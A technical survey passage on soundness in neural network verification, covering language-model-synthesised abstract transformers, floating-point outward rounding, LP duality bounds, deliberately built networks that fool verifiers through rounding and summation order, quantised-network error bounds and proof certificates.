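In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) describe a compiler, Neuton, that automates this translation, and prove that the translation preserves the meaning of the rules. Designers can therefore try new rules by editing a short specification, without writing the array code by hand. The team ran eight verifiers on 32 networks. One of their new designs, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 and at least as fast on half of them.

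### Rules proposed by language models

The system in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, from November 2025, uses ProveSound to filter rules that language models write.

1. A language model receives a description of the activation function, the abstract domain and the ConstraintFlow language, with two worked examples. It proposes several rules.
2. A program looks for syntax and type errors, and a second model tries to repair them.
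3. ProveSound either proves a rule sound, which ends the search, or returns counterexamples.
4. A cost function measures how badly each unsound rule fails. The rule with the lowest cost goes into the next prompt together with its counterexamples.

One test function was HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3 and stays there. For intervals that extend past both bends, the model Llama 4 Maverick proposed the chord between the end points as both the lower and the upper line. On [−4, 4] this chord is x/8 + 1/2. At x = 3 it equals 0.875, which is 0.125 too low for an upper line. The system computes such violations at sampled points, gives more weight to points where the function is steep, and takes the largest result, which was 0.023 for this proposal. On [−4, 4], (x + 3)/7 is a sound lower line and (x + 4)/7 is a sound upper line.

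Each new rule has to lower the cost by more than 0.0001, so the search can make only finitely many improvements, at most 230 from a starting cost of 0.023. The model might stop finding improvements, so the system also limits the number of attempts.

GPT-5 found a sound HardSigmoid rule without any feedback from counterexamples. GPT-4o needed several rounds of it, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed more. Without the cost function, most of Llama's rules were unsound. Without the repair step as well, many weren't valid programs. The reported results are the best of several runs.

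The table shows the share of correctly classified MNIST images that DeepPoly, using GPT-5's rules, proved robust to pixel changes of up to 0.005. All the networks had ordinary training.

| Activation function | Network | GPT-5's rule | ConstraintFlow's hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 × 200 | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| HardTanh | 3 × 100 | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| ReLU6 | 3 × 100 | 73.0% | None |
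| HardSigmoid | 3 × 100 | 23.2% | None |
| HardSwish | 3 × 100 | 19.0% | None |
| GELU | 3 × 100 | 94.0% | None |
| ELU | 3 × 100 | 14.0% | None |

Where a hand-written rule existed, GPT-5's rule was equivalent to it. "None" means only that ConstraintFlow has no hand-written rule, since α-CROWN, for example, has hand-made lines for GELU. For HardSigmoid, the main results give 100% for an adversarially trained 6 × 500 network on MNIST, but the appendix gives 29% for a network with the same description.

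A more serious problem is that ProveSound can't check the rules for GELU, ELU and sigmoid, because Z3 doesn't handle these functions, so the researchers checked the rules by hand. GELU is not monotonic, but the published description of its rule assumes it is and takes the function's values at the ends of the input interval as the neuron's bounds. On [−2, 1] this gives about [−0.05, 0.84], but GELU(−0.75) is about −0.17. The rule's two linear bounds are sound, but if the software also uses these intervals, some of its GELU proofs may be false.

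A sound rule can still be nearly useless, because the cost function measures only unsoundness. For any interval with 0 in its interior, GPT-5's sigmoid rule uses the constants 0 and 1 as its lower and upper bounds, which are sound but looser than a box.

### Rounding outwards

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of every operation. A computed lower bound may therefore be slightly above the true one. The standard remedy, outward rounding, rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three significant decimal digits, the sum 1.23 + 0.0456 = 1.2756 becomes the interval [1.27, 1.28], which contains the exact result.

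Zonotopes and linear bounds also have rounded coefficients, so the verifier has to cover the resulting error over the whole range of the variable. If it stores a noise term's coefficient of 1/3 as 0.333, the error is at most 0.00034 because the noise term lies in [−1, 1]. Adding 0.00034 to the error term keeps the enclosure sound.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) compares how verifiers account for rounding error. DeepPoly evaluates its final linear expression with outward-rounded intervals. DeepZ widens the result further, so even for a plain sum of constants its interval is strictly wider than the one from interval arithmetic. Both methods guarantee an interval that contains the exact real result.

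Outward rounding loses little precision in one operation, but the loss builds up over many layers. It also takes more time, since each result needs two roundings, and fast matrix libraries usually round to the nearest number instead. Exact fractions would avoid rounding, but they get longer with every multiplication.

### Why a solver's answer is not yet a proof

Ordinary linear programming solvers also calculate in floating point, and they accept solutions that violate the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so the minimum they report can be slightly higher than the true one. If a verifier needs a bound above 0 and the true minimum is just below 0, this error can produce a false proof.

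Linear programming duality provides a remedy that takes little computation, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, even if they aren't the best ones. In the earlier bound on a − z/2 for a ReLU with z in [−2, 2], the exact multipliers of a ≥ 0 and a − z ≥ 0 are both 1/2, and they give a minimum of 0. If the solver instead returns 0.4999 and 0.5001, multiplying and adding gives a ≥ 0.5001z, so a − z/2 ≥ 0.0001z ≥ −0.0002. The verifier should use −0.0002, which is slightly loose but sound, and ignore the solver's reported minimum.

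Not all verifiers include such precautions. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network to cause numerical errors in verifiers. Szász and colleagues tested verifiers on this network and found that MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly gave false proofs, while DeepPoly, DeepZ and β-CROWN did not. They attribute the false proofs to the verifiers' use of optimisation.

### The network as it is deployed

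Outward rounding keeps the enclosure sound for the network as a function on real numbers. The network that people run also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function. Its output can even depend on the order of additions. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together, and it may change between runs.

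Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate proofs of robustness. They constructed adversarial images that exploit these errors in networks trained to be robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10. CROWN, too, can return wrong results if an attacker can also change the network's weights or architecture.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment where they run. Some classified 98% of MNIST test images correctly in one environment and 0.1% in another. A verifier that covered all environments would therefore never report such a network as robust. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ. All ten configurations missed behaviour that appears only at a numerical precision different from the verifier's. Of three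 networks whose behaviour depends on the order of additions, all ten configurations handled the easiest correctly, four handled the next, and none handled the hardest.

These networks were built deliberately, so the results don't show how often proofs fail for networks that nobody has manipulated. The hardest network's hidden behaviour never appeared in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, although floating-point arithmetic allows it. But the results matter to anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted source. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the verifier would still analyse the real-valued function.

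If the deployed program always adds in the same known order, interval analysis is sound for it as long as the analysis uses the same order, precision and rounding. If the order can vary, an interval computed for one order may miss results from another. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

However, a verifier doesn't need to find the worst order of summation if it accepts a looser bound that holds for every order. A standard result in numerical analysis gives such a bound. In 32-bit arithmetic without overflow or underflow, the rounding error in a weighted sum of n inputs is at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the absolute values of its terms. For 784 inputs and terms whose absolute values sum to 100, the bound is about 0.005. The actual error is usually much smaller, so widening every interval by this amount would make the analysis less precise, and the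 extra width would grow in later layers. Szász and colleagues don't propose a verifier that is sound for deployed networks, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment.

### Networks that calculate with integers

Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as another way to avoid the problem. These store weights and neuron values as integers with few bits, and integer sums that don't overflow give the same result in any order. But quantisation changes the network much more than floating-point rounding does, so a proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the quantised one.

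*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the difference between the original and quantised networks' outputs over a whole perturbation set. If no output changes by more than δ, and the original network's score for the correct class always exceeds every other score by more than 2δ, the quantised network also predicts the correct class.

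Each neuron of the quantised network rounds its input to a whole number and clamps it to a range from 0 to some limit C. The graph of this function is a staircase with flat ends, which again has no best enclosing zonotope. Debbas and colleagues treat rounding and clamping as one operation with one noise term, and enclose the graph between two parallel lines with the smallest possible gap.

Suppose C = 3 and the input lies in [−1, 4]. Their rule gives two lines with a slope of 6/7 and a vertical gap of 9/7, or about 1.29. If the verifier encloses rounding and clamping separately, the gap is at least 1.5, even if it uses the bound [−1, 4] on the rounded value. Separate enclosures also need two noise terms instead of one.

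The more precise version adds constraints on the noise terms, for example that the output can't be negative, and finds the bounds with linear programs. The experiments used ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, three bit widths and five perturbation sizes around a single input. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the quantisation error and the average time, with the symbolic analysis in QEBVerif, an earlier tool, for comparison.

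| Perturbation size | Zonotope | Zonotope with constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| 6/256 | 7.7 (1 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 13/256 | 175.0 (3 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 19/256 | 512.2 (1 ms) | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 (3 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

The zonotopes with constraints were the most precise for small perturbations, but QEBVerif was more precise for larger ones. This is probably because Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks separately and then subtract the results, so the noise terms added by each analysis don't cancel, as in the subtraction network at the start. At 19/256, the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between bit widths, so they mostly reflected the looseness of the analysis rather than the effect of quantisation.

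Debbas and colleagues prove that their rule is sound over the real numbers, but they compute their tighter bounds with HiGHS, a linear programming solver that uses floating-point arithmetic. They describe no correction for rounding errors in its results. If HiGHS takes more than two seconds, the program uses the plain zonotope bound instead.

### How unsound verifiers are caught

Most benchmarks are poor at revealing false proofs. If a verifier reports "proved" and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the claim is true. Researchers, including Zombori and Szász and their colleagues, therefore also build networks with planted counterexamples. Any verifier that returns "proved" for one of these networks is unsound. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of soundness, because each network tests only one weakness. Szász and colleagues attribute the four correct results on the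 second of their order-sensitive networks to luck, because wider intervals or a different order of additions happened to cover the hidden behaviour.

Competitions can catch some unsound results by comparing verifiers. If one tool returns a counterexample, the organisers can run the network on it, and if it holds up, every tool that reported "proved" was wrong. In VNN-COMP, one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. Running the network also exposes invalid counterexamples, like Agate's in 2026. But a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample, and an unsound tool scores full points whenever the property is true.

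A proof certificate lets users check a single answer without trusting the verifier. For a ReLU network, it can list the cases into which the verifier split the problem and the multipliers that prove the bound in each. A separate, much simpler program confirms that the cases cover all inputs, multiplies the constraints by their multipliers, adds them using exact fractions, and compares the result with the claimed bound. Because this check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, a correct checker will reject any false claim caused by errors in the verifier's search, solver or rounding.

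Checking a certificate takes extra time, and one with millions of cases can be very large. Sigmoid networks also need a proof that each line encloses its curve, which arithmetic on fractions alone can't provide. And a certificate applies only to the network and specification it describes. If the checker treats the weights as exact real numbers, it will accept a correct certificate for one of Szász and colleagues' networks, even though the deployed network misclassifies almost every image in some environments.
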